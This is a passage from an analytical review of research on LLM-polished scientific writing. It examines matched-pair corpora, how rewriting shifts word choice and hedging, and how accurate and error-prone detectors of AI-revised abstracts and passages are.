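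The same test results can be used to check the 2023 shares. If every revised abstract in early 2023 had come from the grammar prompt, the classifiers would have labelled 18.3% of them as grammar revisions and mistaken 2.6% for originals, so grammar would make up 18.8% of the abstracts counted as revised. Any mixture with the other five prompts would give a lower figure, so no mixture of the six could produce the reported 22%. The reported shares for readability, 1.7% and 6.5%, are too low. Even if nobody had used that prompt, the classifiers would have mistakenly put at least 7% of the revised abstracts in that group.

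So either the classifiers made different mistakes on real abstracts than on the test set, or authors' revisions did not resemble GPT-3.5's replies to these six prompts, or, likely, both. Some authors used newer models, such as GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and some edited the reply before posting it. The test figures also combine eight fields, while the revised abstracts of 2023 came disproportionately from computer science.

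The classifiers also labelled 7.75% of untouched abstracts in the test as revised, mostly for clarity (4.2%) or grammar (2.2%). Cong and Zhu correct for these false alarms by subtracting the average rate from before November 2022. But in early 2023, the estimated rates of real clarity and grammar revisions were only about a quarter of these error rates, so a small change in the error rates would greatly change the estimates. If false alarms were a fifth more common in 2023 than in the baseline, clarity's share would have been about 30% at both the start and the end of the year, and grammar's share would have fallen by about 4 percentage points rather than 12.

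Such an increase is plausible. Human writing changes slowly, and the baseline period probably includes abstracts that Cong and Zhu used to train the classifiers. The classifiers would tend to label those abstracts more accurately than new ones. The reported fall in clarity and grammar requests is therefore weak evidence of a change in what authors asked for.

The growth in comprehensive revisions is more credible. In the test, the classifiers recognised most of these revisions and put only 0.4% of the originals in that group, while the estimated rate rose almost tenfold over the year. But the label only means that an abstract resembles what GPT-3.5 wrote in response to this prompt. Those replies were only about 11% shorter than the originals, while the other five prompts produced much larger cuts. An abstract might therefore get the same label if its author typed "polish this" and then restored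 some lost detail.

Cong and Zhu also report that comprehensive revision was least common in mathematics, and less common among senior researchers. The comparison between fields is weaker than the one by seniority, because each field had its own classifier and differences between the classifiers may explain some of the gap.

### What dataset builders assume

Geng and colleagues wrote two prompts to represent opposite ends of what an author might do. The short one, "Revise the following sentences", is meant for authors who only want light help. The rest of that prompt is about the format of the reply. The long one stands for a researcher who wants as much editing as the model can offer. It tells the model to act as an editor and reviewer for leading journals and gives it six guidelines:

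1. Correct grammar, spelling and punctuation.
2. Use formal and precise language, without contractions or flowery phrases.
3. Improve the flow, and split sentences that are too complex.
4. Replace weak or repeated words with more precise academic ones.
5. Leave the scientific meaning, the data, variable names, formulas and citations alone.
6. Cut anything redundant.

The short prompt includes no instruction to edit lightly, and most of the models did not. Geng and colleagues found that, for every model except Claude 3 Haiku, the two rewritten versions of an abstract had more words in common with each other than with the original. A short prompt is therefore a poor way to simulate a light edit, at least with these models. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that authors use far more than two prompts.

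Huang and colleagues use a single polishing prompt, in which they ask the model to rewrite a passage "to improve its fluency and clarity" and to keep the meaning.

| Source of the prompt | What it asks for | What it tells the model to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Miletić and Falk, four quoted examples | A general improvement, or better coherence, grammar, tone or readability | Nothing |
| Cong and Zhu | One of five qualities or all of them, at the standard of a leading venue | The core meaning |
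| Geng and colleagues, short | A revision | Nothing |
| Geng and colleagues, long | Thorough editing for clarity, coherence and academic tone | Meaning, data, formulas, citations, technical terms |
| Huang and colleagues | Better fluency and clarity | The meaning |
| Mei, after a reply she disliked | An edit | Her own language, as far as possible |

Mei's prompt is the only one in the table that asks the model to keep the author's wording. The others ask it at most to keep the content, which it can do while replacing nearly every phrase. If many authors add a condition like hers, real polished passages will be less heavily edited than the corpora suggest.

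The dataset prompts also apply to any passage, without identifying specific problems in a paragraph, such as a missing link between two claims or a definition that comes too late. Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2025) built *ParaRev*, a dataset of revised paragraphs from scientific papers, with an instruction describing each revision. Detailed instructions gave significantly better automated revisions than general ones with every model and on every measure they tried. Authors who notice this have a reason to write specific instructions, but the matched-pair corpora contain no prompts of this kind.

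### What a single prompt leaves out

In all four corpora, each polished passage is the model's reply to a single prompt. Geng and colleagues sent their prompts in automated batches, so the model never saw an earlier message. An author who works in a chat, like Mei, gives the model the earlier drafts, complaints and explanations along with the latest request.

When an author asks for improvements over several rounds, the model rewrites its own previous output each time, so less of the human wording is likely to survive. If the author objects to the changes instead, a later version may be closer to the draft than the first reply was. A corpus with only one round of rewriting per passage includes neither case.

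When authors revise an LLM's rewrite, they are likely to remove the phrases that sound most like a machine, as Mei did when she discarded most of ChatGPT's book description. A detector that relies on such phrases would therefore work better on stored LLM replies than on published text.

Translations are harder to put into matched pairs. When a researcher drafts a paragraph in Chinese and a model translates it, the researcher supplies the ideas and their order, but the model chooses all the English words, so the translation has no English original to pair with. Researchers could pair it with the Chinese draft, but comparing words across two languages would not measure the degree of editing in the usual sense. None of the four corpora includes translated passages.

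Huang and colleagues combined all of these steps in writing their own paper, according to their statement on AI use. They drafted most of the main text, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 polish it, and then revised it again. They wrote some passages in Chinese, had the same models translate them, and revised the translations. The models also generated most of the first draft of the appendix, which the authors reviewed and revised.

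By contrast, nobody revised the polished passages in their training data after the model rewrote them once. The statement is unusually detailed, but it doesn't identify the translated passages, so even this paper could not serve as labelled data without more information from its authors.

According to the statement, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 wrote the experimental prompts from key points that the authors supplied, and the authors checked them. The polishing prompt stands in for what a scientist would type, but a language model wrote it, and it is longer and more careful than the requests that Miletić and Falk's colleagues reported.

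Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this prompt does not match what authors do. They trained a version of their detector to separate human, polished and generated text, and applied it to recent arXiv papers. It labelled at most 1.1% of the passages as polished in any month, but up to 31.1% as generated. They suggest that authors now commonly go beyond polishing.

Another possible explanation is that a passage a model has translated, or polished over several rounds, might resemble generated text more than it resembles a single reply to their prompt. One could test this by running known human drafts through those workflows and seeing which label the detector gives the results.

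## What does rewriting change in scientific prose?

Authors' prompts vary a good deal, but models often respond to different prompts with similar changes. Matched pairs let researchers count those changes.

### Words

Word frequency is the easiest change to measure. Miletić and Falk counted the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in their 3,000 pairs, treating "utilizes" and "utilized" as forms of "utilize". The rate for "utilize" rose from 257.1 per million tokens in the originals to 1,905.7 in the rewrites. Since rates also vary by chance, especially for rare words, they ranked the words by a log-likelihood score, which is high when the two counts would be very unlikely if rewriting had no effect on the word.

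They publish rates and not counts, but the counts can be recovered. The lowest rates in their tables, 2.0 and 2.1 per million, must each stand for a single occurrence. This implies about 490,000 tokens of original text and 485,000 of rewritten text. At those sizes, "utilize" occurs about 126 times in the originals and 925 times in the rewritten versions, or 1,051 times in all. The score then takes three steps:

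1. If rewriting made no difference, the 1,051 occurrences would divide in proportion to the size of the two sets, giving about 528 and 523.
2. For each set, multiply the observed count by the natural logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected one. This gives 126 × ln(126/528) = −180.5 and 925 × ln(925/523) = 527.5.
3. Add the two results and double the sum, which gives 694.

The published score is 693.9, so the recovered counts are at least very close. Miletić and Falk treat a change as significant when its score exceeds 15.13. If each occurrence were independent of the others, a word whose true frequency had not changed would exceed that score about once in 10,000 times.

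A high score is evidence that a change is real, but it doesn't measure its size. In published language-processing papers, "utilize" roughly doubled after ChatGPT, from 222 to 454 per million, while in the matched pairs it rose more than sevenfold. The score for the published papers is still 12 times higher, at 8,254, because each period contains about 100 million tokens.

Many of the changes appear to replace a plain word with a more formal one. The table pairs words of similar meaning and gives their rates per million tokens before and after rewriting.

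| Became rarer | Became more common |
|---|---|
| use: 4,396 → 2,934 | utilize: 257 → 1,906 |
| show: 1,553 → 661 | demonstrate: 351 → 954 |
| work (noun): 2,037 → 977 | study (noun): 880 → 2,250 |
| problem: 765 → 288 | challenge (noun): 398 → 1,080 |
| many: 673 → 363 | various: 461 → 1,473 |
| also: 1,541 → 898 | additionally: 141 → 816 |

In recovered counts, the rewritten versions have 730 fewer instances of "use" and 799 more of "utilize". They have 319 fewer of "also" and 327 more of "additionally". The close match makes it likely that GPT-3.5 replaced one word with the other, but the totals don't prove that it did so each time, and "employ" also became more common.

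Even "utilize", with a score of 694, is of little use for classifying a single passage. Its 925 occurrences can appear in at most 925 of the 3,000 rewritten paragraphs, so at least two thirds of those paragraphs don't contain it. People also use the word, so if LLMs had rewritten one passage in ten and these rates of use held, 55% of its occurrences would be in human passages. Word counts are more useful for large collections, where researchers can estimate the share of rewritten text without labelling any passage.

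The evidence for longer phrases is weaker. Miletić and Falk counted five-word sequences in the pairs, and only "it is important to note," which rose from 5 occurrences to 35, clearly passes their significance threshold of 15.13. "Paper is organized as follows" fell from 15 to 3 while "paper is structured as follows" rose from 5 to 18. This looks like the same kind of swap, but neither change is significant by that threshold.

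Some of the same changes appear with other models and kinds of text. In Shan and colleagues' edited texts, which come from five domains and three open-weight models, "additionally" was 6.1 times as common as in human text, close to the 5.8 times in Miletić and Falk's pairs. "Notably" was 27 times as common, compared with 7 times in the pairs. However, phrases beginning "it is important to" were less than a fifth as common as in human text, whereas GPT-3.5 made them more common. A list of expressions that one model overuses can therefore mislead when applied to another, and the words that models overuse also change between generations.

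### How much of the change in published papers comes from rewriting?

Miletić and Falk found that 13% of the words they compared (9,353 of 71,993) changed significantly in frequency between papers from 2020–2022 and papers from mid-2023 to 2024. Some of the biggest changes are unrelated to style. The five-word phrases that rose most in frequency come from questions about data that "name or uniquely identify individuals". These questions are probably part of a checklist that conferences in the field attach to papers.

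"Underscore" rose from 2.5 to 53.5 per million in the published papers, but it isn't among the 100 verbs that increased most clearly in the pairs, so GPT-3.5 polishing probably doesn't explain most of that rise. Authors may have used newer models by then, or asked models to do something other than polish an introduction.

Words can also change meaning. Miletić and Falk grouped sentences from the published papers by how they used "utilize". In one group, where it meant using something to its full potential, 60% of the sentences came from the earlier papers. In another, where it meant only "use", 56% came from the later papers. This is consistent with a formal word becoming a routine substitute for a plain one, though the shift is modest and Miletić and Falk chose the example sentences by hand.

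Some trends in published papers are the opposite of those in the matched pairs. "Furthermore" became 2.6 times as common when GPT-3.5 rewrote the paragraphs. But *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026), a time-series analysis of papers on AI, quantitative biology, statistics and medicine, estimated negative changes for both "furthermore" and "moreover" in all four groups. Newer models may use these words less, or authors may now delete them because readers associate them with ChatGPT. Either way, a detector that learned from GPT-3.5's connectives would rely on the wrong words in recent papers.

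### Grammar, punctuation and references

Miletić and Falk looked beyond single words and measured about 1,000 features of each paragraph, from word length and punctuation to emotional vocabulary. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the odds that a paragraph belongs to one of two groups, holding the other features constant.

The results would be hard to interpret with 1,000 overlapping features, so the researchers reduced the number in stages. First they dropped features that never varied and kept one from each group of closely related features, which left 145. Next they fitted the regression repeatedly to different parts of a sample of 200,000 paragraphs from published papers, and kept the 45 features that changed the odds by at least 5%, and in the same direction, in every fit. Finally they chose the strongest features of each type, such as syntax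 or sentiment, leaving 24.

These 24 features poorly separated paragraphs published before ChatGPT from those published after it, with an AUROC of 0.65 and a pseudo-R², a measure of how much the features improve the model's fit, of 5.6%. In the matched pairs, the same features explained 29% of the variance between originals and rewritten versions. The two percentages come from different kinds of regression, so they are only roughly comparable.

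A gap like this is expected because one paragraph in each pair is rewritten, while the papers from 2023 and 2024 contain an unknown mixture of rewritten and untouched paragraphs. Miletić and Falk also chose the features using the published papers, so the features were not tuned to GPT-3.5's output. Features chosen using the pairs would probably explain more than 29%.

The table gives the main differences they report.

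| | More typical of LLM use | More typical of human text |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Longer words, and words that people learn later in life | More varied vocabulary and verbs, though not in every comparison |
| Sentences | Adverbial clauses, negations | Conjunctions, compounds |
| Punctuation | Commas, possibly dashes | Brackets |
| Names and dates | Proper nouns in general | Names of organisations, dates |

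Adverbial clauses (such as those beginning with "while" or "because"), punctuation and greater use of proper nouns had a strong influence in both settings. These are the best candidates for general marks of rewriting in this corpus. The evidence for sentiment is less consistent. Words expressing trust, such as "confirm" and "support", were more typical of the earlier papers, but there was no clear evidence of this in the pairs.

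The later papers contain more stopwords (very common words such as "the", "of" and "is") than the earlier ones, but GPT-3.5's rewritten versions contain fewer than the originals. Stopword use was also the most important feature for separating the two periods, so this kind of rewriting cannot explain the strongest stylistic change in the published papers. Changes in what papers contain may be part of the reason. The corpus includes text other than ordinary prose, such as the checklist phrases, and recent papers on language models often reprint their prompts.

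The difference in dates comes mostly from citations. Miletić and Falk explain that LLMs often remove references when asked to improve a passage, and references in this field usually include a year. They don't report how many references disappeared. Losing a reference is more serious for an author than gaining an unwanted "utilize", because the sentence may still read well even though its claim no longer has a source. Missing references are also an unreliable signal for a detector, since careful authors will restore them before publishing.

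### Length and the strength of claims

Rewriting can make a text much shorter, depending on the prompt. The original abstracts in Cong and Zhu's comparison averaged 186 words and 6.7 sentences. The five prompts that removed about a quarter of the words also removed more than one sentence. Average sentence length fell only from about 28 words to between 26 and 27, so most of the reduction came from having fewer sentences.

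The Miletić and Falk pairs show almost no shortening. The recovered totals imply about 163 tokens per original paragraph and 162 per rewritten one. Cong and Zhu used the same GPT-3.5 family, so the prompts probably explain most of the difference between the two results, though abstracts and introductions may also behave differently. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, compared human, rewritten and generated abstracts and found that those with LLM involvement varied less in length. Uniform length may be a more general trait than short length, but it can only be measured across a collection, so it doesn't help to judge a single abstract.

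Cong and Zhu also scored the abstracts against a set of writing rules from earlier research. The rewritten versions used the present tense a little more often. Words signalling importance became 36% to 70% more common, depending on the prompt, while words signalling novelty became 9% to 22% rarer. Superlatives became less common relative to comparatives. Cong and Zhu's table shows adjectives and adverbs rising from 14.9% of all words to between 15.8% and 16.5%, depending on the prompt, although their introduction describes GPT-3.5 as reducing them.

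Rewriting probably affects science most by removing hedges, words such as "appear", "almost" and "largely" that limit a claim. Cong and Zhu write that hedges fell by roughly a third, but their table shows a drop of about 60% with all six prompts. Shortening alone can't explain this, because the comprehensive prompt cut 59% of the hedges but only 11% of the words.

Hedging has also declined in published abstracts. In *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers, hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after LLMs came into use, a drop of 22.8%. This drop is smaller than in the pairs, as one would expect if LLMs rewrote only some of the abstracts. But the two studies use different lists of hedges, and *SciZoom* compares different papers from before and after LLMs came into use, so other changes in the field may have contributed.

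Rewriting can also change the kind of claim a paper makes. Cong and Zhu print six rewritten versions of an abstract about why Adam, a common method for training neural networks, does worse on new data than an older method. The original uses "prove" for a result about Adam and "provably" for a desirable property of the paper's own method. None of the six versions keeps either word. Instead of "We prove", the clarity and grammar versions have "Our findings confirm", the readability and comprehensive versions have "We find", and the objectivity version has "Evidence suggests". These phrases make a mathematical result look like an experimental one, even though every prompt told the model to preserve the core meaning. This is a single example, but a polishing model can easily treat this distinction as a matter of style.

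Readers may well prefer rewritten prose. When Miletić and Falk asked 20 researchers to compare versions, most preferences leaned towards the rewritten one as clearer and more exciting. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 2 (strongest preference), the average was 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement, 0.12 for authenticity, and 0.08 for trustworthiness, which was not statistically significant. The sampled pairs differed a lot, so typical rewriting would probably produce a weaker preference. Miletić and Falk did not ask the researchers whether the two versions made the same claims.

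### How editing differs from generation

Shan and colleagues' comparison of human, generated and edited text rests mainly on two measures of vocabulary.

Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The phrase "the model and the data and the code" has five different words out of eight, so its diversity is 0.63. Entropy measures how evenly words are used in a text and equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each word's share of the text. The same phrase has an entropy of 2.16, while eight different words would have an entropy of 3, the maximum for a text of that length.

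Generated text scored higher on both measures across most of the eight models and five domains in the study (arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, Reddit answers and Reddit stories). *LLM-REVal* (2025) gives a similar result for whole research papers. In LLM-written papers, 43% of the words were distinct, compared with 26% in human papers. Some of that gap comes from length, because the LLM papers were shorter and shorter texts repeat fewer words.

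Shan and colleagues had the three editing models rework 980 human texts from these domains with 31 prompts, producing 273,420 edited texts, or 279 per original. How far the results generalise depends more on the number of originals than on the total. The prompts also differ from those scientists report using. One is for fixing spelling, grammar and punctuation, but others are for adding humour, a short story, or "sounds, smells, textures, and other sensory elements".

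Shan and colleagues report the changes as effect sizes, the average change divided by how much the changes vary from text to text. Across all the edited texts, diversity rose by 0.24 and entropy fell by 0.28. Both changes are small, and they differ from the pattern in generated text, where both measures rise.

Their breakdown by type of text and prompt gives a different picture for science.

| | Lexical diversity | Entropy | Number of words |
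|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts, all prompts | +0.39 | +0.69 | +0.50 |
| All domains, prompts asking for concision | +0.80 | −0.61 | −0.70 |
| All domains, prompts asking for more detail | +0.07 | +0.47 | +0.19 |
| All domains, grammar prompt | −0.30 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

In arXiv abstracts, editing raised both diversity and entropy, as generation does. Miletić and Falk also found higher entropy in rewritten scientific paragraphs, but lower diversity on a different measure. So the claim that editing lowers entropy doesn't seem to hold for scientific prose.

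Length probably explains much of the variation. A text of eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits, and cutting it to four different words lowers the entropy to 2 bits without changing its diversity. In a longer text, cutting also removes repeated words, so diversity tends to rise. Prompts for concision lower entropy and raise diversity, while prompts for more detail raise entropy. Shan and colleagues checked that length did not drive their results for generated text, but the pattern for edited text follows length closely.

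Their results on the share of content words are also inconsistent. Overall, they report a very large fall (effect size −3.10) and call it the main mark of editing. But in their breakdown by prompt, the share rose for seven of the eight types and stayed level for grammar correction. It also rose in four of the five domains, including arXiv. An average can't fall sharply when almost all of its parts rise, so one set of figures must be wrong or measured differently. The breakdown agrees better with Miletić and Falk, who found fewer stopwords in rewritten text. For scientific papers, a small increase in the share is more plausible than a large decrease.

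The distinction between the two categories is also unclear for abstracts. Shan and colleagues print an example prompt for "generated" arXiv text that includes an existing abstract and asks the model to rephrase it. By the definitions used here, the result is a rewritten version.

Shan and colleagues tested whether a detector trained without edited text can recognise it. They trained a simple classifier on their 14 style features to separate human from generated text, which it did with about 93% accuracy, and then applied it to the edited texts. It flagged about 28% of them overall. The rate was only 9% for texts in which the LLM had changed up to a fifth of the text, rose to 32% for those with 60% to 80% changed, and fell to 27% for the most heavily edited.

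A detector of this kind would therefore label most polished passages as human. Even if it finds few machine-written passages in a collection of papers, many authors may have used an LLM to polish their prose. Training on edited text with the same features helps only to a limited extent. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a classifier trained to separate human from edited text caught 34% of the edited texts, while one trained on generated text caught 91% of the generated texts. The 14 features don't capture which words a text contains, so "notably" counts the same as any other seven-letter word. Detectors that take the text itself as input can use word choice.

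## How well do detectors trained on matched passages work on similar data?

With their 14 style features, Shan and colleagues detected only about a third of edited texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. Detectors that take the text itself as input do much better, at least when the test passages come from the same kind of paper, rewriting model and prompt as the training passages. Cong and Zhu's detectors, trained on GPT-3.5's revisions of arXiv abstracts, are an example.

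### From an abstract to a score

Cong and Zhu started with all-mpnet-base-v2, a Microsoft model that converts a sentence or paragraph into an embedding of 768 numbers. Embeddings mostly reflect meaning, and an abstract and its rewritten version mean nearly the same thing, so fine-tuning has to make them depend on the wording as well.

The finished detector processes an abstract in three steps:

1. The embedding model turns the abstract into 768 numbers.
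2. A small network of one to three layers multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and combines them into a single score *s*.
3. The detector converts the score into a probability that GPT-3.5 revised the abstract, usually with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−*s*). A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 3 gives 95%, and a score of −3 gives 5%.

The detector then apparently picks the likelier label, which amounts to a threshold of 50%.

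Cong and Zhu chose the size of the small network by dividing the training abstracts into five parts. They trained on four parts and checked the result on the fifth, using each part in turn for the check. They stopped training once the results of these checks no longer improved. This produced 48 detectors, one for each combination of eight fields and six kinds of revision, that separate originals from revisions.

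They also looked for traces of revision in 1,000 abstracts by subtracting each original's embedding from that of its revision and plotting the differences in two dimensions with t-SNE. The points did not all fall at zero, which they take as a sign that the revisions differ in meaning from the originals. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE arranges points according to which ones are neighbours and would spread them out even if the differences were tiny. The detectors' accuracy on new abstracts is a much better test.

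### Results on new abstracts

The training set has 273,490 texts, and the test set, from the following two months, has 63,904. The reported figures fit an equal split between originals and revisions, so all the false-positive rates in the table are calculated as *r*(1 − *P*)/*P*, where *r* is the detection rate and *P* is the precision. For clarity revisions in the test set, this gives 0.975 × 0.040 / 0.960, or 4.1%.

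| Kind of revision | Accuracy, training | Accuracy, test | Detection rate, test | False-positive rate, training | False-positive rate, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and conciseness | 98.4% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Formality | 99.6% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Objectivity | 99.2% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Readability | 99.4% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Grammar and syntax | 96.9% | 95.1% | 96.2% | 3.5% | 5.9% |
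| Comprehensive | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

Cong and Zhu's detection accuracy on new abstracts ranges from 95.1% to 98.6%. The range given in their text, 96.9% to 99.6%, is for the training sample. They also write that precision, recall and F1 on new abstracts all exceed 96%, but precision for grammar revisions is 94.2%.

Accuracy was less than two percentage points lower on the test set than on the training set, but the false-positive rates were 1.7 to 3.5 times as high. This adds to the doubts about the estimated shares of each kind of revision in 2023, because the baseline that Cong and Zhu subtracted probably includes training abstracts.

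The test figures also mainly reflect performance in the large fields. Mathematics, physics and computer science made up about 90% of arXiv's papers in 2021, while finance made up 0.5%. If the finance detectors had mislabelled every text, the overall accuracy would have dropped by only about half a point.

### Why accurate detectors still raise many false alarms

As with Yang and colleagues' detector, precision falls when revised texts are rarer than in the balanced test set. Cong and Zhu estimate that GPT had revised about 3.5% of mathematics abstracts by the end of 2023. If a detector trained on equal numbers of human and revised abstracts gives an abstract a 90% probability of revision, the odds are 9 to 1. With only 3.5% of the collection revised, those odds must be multiplied by 0.035/0.965, which gives about 0.33 to 1, or a probability of 25%. The detector would still flag the abstract,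 although it is probably human-written.

In a collection of 10,000 abstracts, 350 of them revised, the comprehensive detector would flag about 346 revised abstracts and 165 human ones, for a precision of 68%. This assumes that it works as well as it did in the test and that all the revisions are comprehensive.

Cong and Zhu's other detectors, which choose between the original and all six kinds of revision, raise more false alarms. They correctly identified only 92.25% of the originals, but they mistook just 0.8% of the revisions for originals, on average. On a test set containing all seven versions of each abstract, these detectors correctly decide whether GPT-3.5 revised a text 98.2% of the time. Errors on human texts hardly affect this figure because only one text in seven is human. In the collection above, about 748 of the 1,095 flagged abstracts would be human.

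The two-way detectors missed 1.7% of revisions on average and wrongly flagged 3.1% of originals. The seven-way detectors therefore miss fewer revisions but raise more false alarms, as one would expect from a lower threshold for flagging text. This is probably because of the training data. If the detector trained on six revisions for every original, it would have learned to choose a revision whenever the evidence was balanced. Geng and colleagues trained detectors to choose between human text and several LLMs and found an even higher error rate, with the detectors labelling about 20% or more of real abstracts as machine text.

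A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms. Cong and Zhu had nearly 32,000 human abstracts in their test set, enough to set a threshold at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would wrongly flag about 32 of them. They don't report how many revisions their detectors would still catch at that rate, and with abstracts this similar the loss could be large.

### Rewriting by several models

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Penetration in Scholarly Writing and Peer Review*, used three rewriting models instead of one. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus each refined the abstracts of 2,831 papers presented up to 2019 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The models also wrote meta-reviews, which summarise the reviewers' comments on a paper. These count as generated text because the models worked from the reviews, without a human draft.

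Their corpus is called ScholarLens and their detectors ScholarDetect. They fine-tuned Longformer, a language model designed for long texts, on 70% of the papers and tested it on the other 30%, keeping each original and its rewritten versions in the same split. For training, they paired each human text with one rewritten version, either always from the same model or from a randomly chosen one. The test set has about 850 original abstracts and 2,550 rewritten ones. They compared their detectors with the existing detectors MAGE, RAIDetect and HNDCDetect.

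The table shows results on abstracts. Zhou and colleagues call their overall score a weighted F1, but its values match ordinary accuracy. The last two columns are approximations derived from the accuracy and the separate F1 scores for human and rewritten text.

| Detector | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 38.0% | 22% | 15% |
| RAIDetect | 69.7% | 73% | 41% |
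| HNDCDetect | 78.4% | 87% | 48% |
| ScholarDetect, trained on abstracts and meta-reviews from all three models | 99.1% | 99.5% | 2% |

Three quarters of the test abstracts are rewritten, so a detector that flagged everything would be 75% accurate. Among the existing detectors, only HNDCDetect beat that, with 78%, and it flagged nearly half the human abstracts. Its accuracy alone would give someone using it on real papers little idea of how unreliable it is.

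ScholarDetect is far better on this data, and its false-positive rate of about 2% is similar to Cong and Zhu's best results. As in their test, though, the rewritten abstracts came from the same models and the same kind of request as the training data. The conference, field and years are also the same. The random split by paper puts papers from every year in both the training and test sets, so this test is easier than Cong and Zhu's split by date.

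### A comparison at a false-positive rate of 0.1%

Huang and colleagues compared more kinds of detector at a much lower false-positive rate. Their results show how much detectors differ on the same scientific passages, but not how well they find polishing, because the machine-written test passages are the regenerated ones.

Huang and colleagues tested three simple classifiers that they trained on the same examples as their own models. The first uses style features such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary richness, the second uses short character sequences, and the third uses single words and word pairs. They also tested Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, two versions of Thai and colleagues' EditLens, and the commercial detector Pangram 4.

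The paper's own detectors are fine-tuned versions of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The LaTeX and text detectors divide a passage into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and average the probabilities computed for each window. The third, SnapJudge, uses an image of the typeset passage. The table gives detection rates for passages by five leading commercial models, averaged over the models.

| Detector | LaTeX, prose | LaTeX, proofs | PDF, prose | PDF, proofs |
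|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style features | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Character sequences | 28.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 14.5% |
| Words and word pairs | 35.9% | 30.8% | 24.7% | 23.8% |
| Binoculars | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| EditLens (Llama version) | 34.0% | 0.7% | 24.5% | 0.0% |
| EditLens (RoBERTa version) | 11.6% | 2.2% | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| Pangram 4, own labels | 79.7% | 36.3% | 69.4% | 32.4% |
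| Pangram 4, adjusted threshold | 90.8% | 87.5% | 87.1% | 65.6% |
| Huang and colleagues' LaTeX detector | 95.7% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues' text detector | – | – | 92.0% | 87.7% |
| SnapJudge (image) | – | – | 92.8% | 91.8% |

The style-feature classifier caught almost nothing, whereas Shan and colleagues' style features caught 91% of generated texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. The texts and features differ, but the stricter threshold used here probably explains much of the gap. The word-based classifier was trained on the same passages as the large models but caught only about a quarter of the generated text from PDFs. Matched data alone is therefore not enough for a strong detector at this stricter threshold, and the underlying language model also matters a great deal.

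The comparison with Pangram is less exact than the others. Its fees limited Huang and colleagues to 2,500 pairs of proofs and 500 pairs of prose passages. They set its adjusted threshold on those 3,000 human passages, compared with about 350,000 for the other detectors, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to three passages. Pangram's own labels are meant for a much lower false-positive rate, which its developers put at 0.004%. At 0.005%, Huang and colleagues' text detector caught 86% of the rewritten prose and 75% of the rewritten proofs, compared with 69% and 32% for Pangram's own labels. Their detector's advantage on proofs is therefore fairly secure, though part of it comes from training on the same kind of passage.

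Detection rates also varied with the model that wrote the passages, which the averages don't show. SnapJudge caught 98.9% of GPT-4.1's prose but 83.8% of Claude Sonnet 5's, and 96.1% of GPT-5.1's proofs but 81.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Its training data included passages by all four models.

Huang and colleagues also tested these detectors on human passages that ten open-weight models had rewritten as a whole. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the text detector caught 13% of the rewritten prose and SnapJudge 7%. Each caught about 8% of the rewritten proofs. For prose generated by the same models, the text detector caught 90% and SnapJudge 91% at the same threshold. A high detection rate for generated passages is therefore a very poor guide to the rate for rewritten ones.

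Training on polished passages seems to help a lot. The version of the text detector that learned polishing as a separate category flagged about 65% of polished prose, at an even lower false-positive rate of 0.005%. The improvement is only approximate because the two tests use different prompts and perhaps different models. The 65% is still far below the 96% to 99% that Cong and Zhu report for revised abstracts, but their detectors flagged human text at least 170 times as often as the 0.01% that Huang and colleagues allowed in the test on rewritten passages, which makes it much easier to catch rewritten text. GPT-3.5's revisions of abstracts may also be easier to recognise than rewritten mathematical prose.

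### What else the detectors could have learned

A detector that separates matched pairs relies on some consistent difference between the two versions, but that difference may not be one of style. If it is a side effect of how the researchers made the pairs, the detector will do worse on real papers.

GPT-3.5 shortened Cong and Zhu's abstracts by 45 to 47 words on average with five of the prompts and by 21 with the comprehensive one. The originals' lengths have a standard deviation of 71 words. If the lengths of both versions have roughly bell-shaped distributions with that spread, the best cut-off on length alone would label about 63% of texts correctly for the five prompts and 56% for the comprehensive one. Length therefore can't explain the detectors' accuracies above 95%. The detectors are also most accurate on the comprehensive revisions, which were shortened the least on average. Length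 could still decide close cases. Testing the detectors on originals and revisions of equal length would measure this, but Cong and Zhu don't describe such a test.

Huang and colleagues' detectors lose some accuracy on short passages, but they still detect more than 80% of generated proofs and 88% of generated prose under 100 words.

Some of the stored GPT-4o replies probably contain more than the rewritten passage, such as a "Revised abstract" heading or a closing remark about what the model changed. Zhou and colleagues list the words that GPT-4o used much more often than the human authors did. For abstracts, the top ten nouns include "abstract", "alterations" and "clarity", and the top ten verbs include "revised", which are odd words for the abstract of a machine-learning paper. A detector could recognise these replies by the extra text without learning anything about style, but real authors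 would delete that text before publishing.

One of their experiments limits how much leftover remarks can matter. Detectors trained only on meta-reviews were still 91.5% accurate on abstracts, so they must have learned something about LLM prose in general. Training on abstracts raised accuracy to 99%, and either the particular style of revised abstracts or leftover remarks could explain the increase. Repeating the test with the remarks removed would show which one does.

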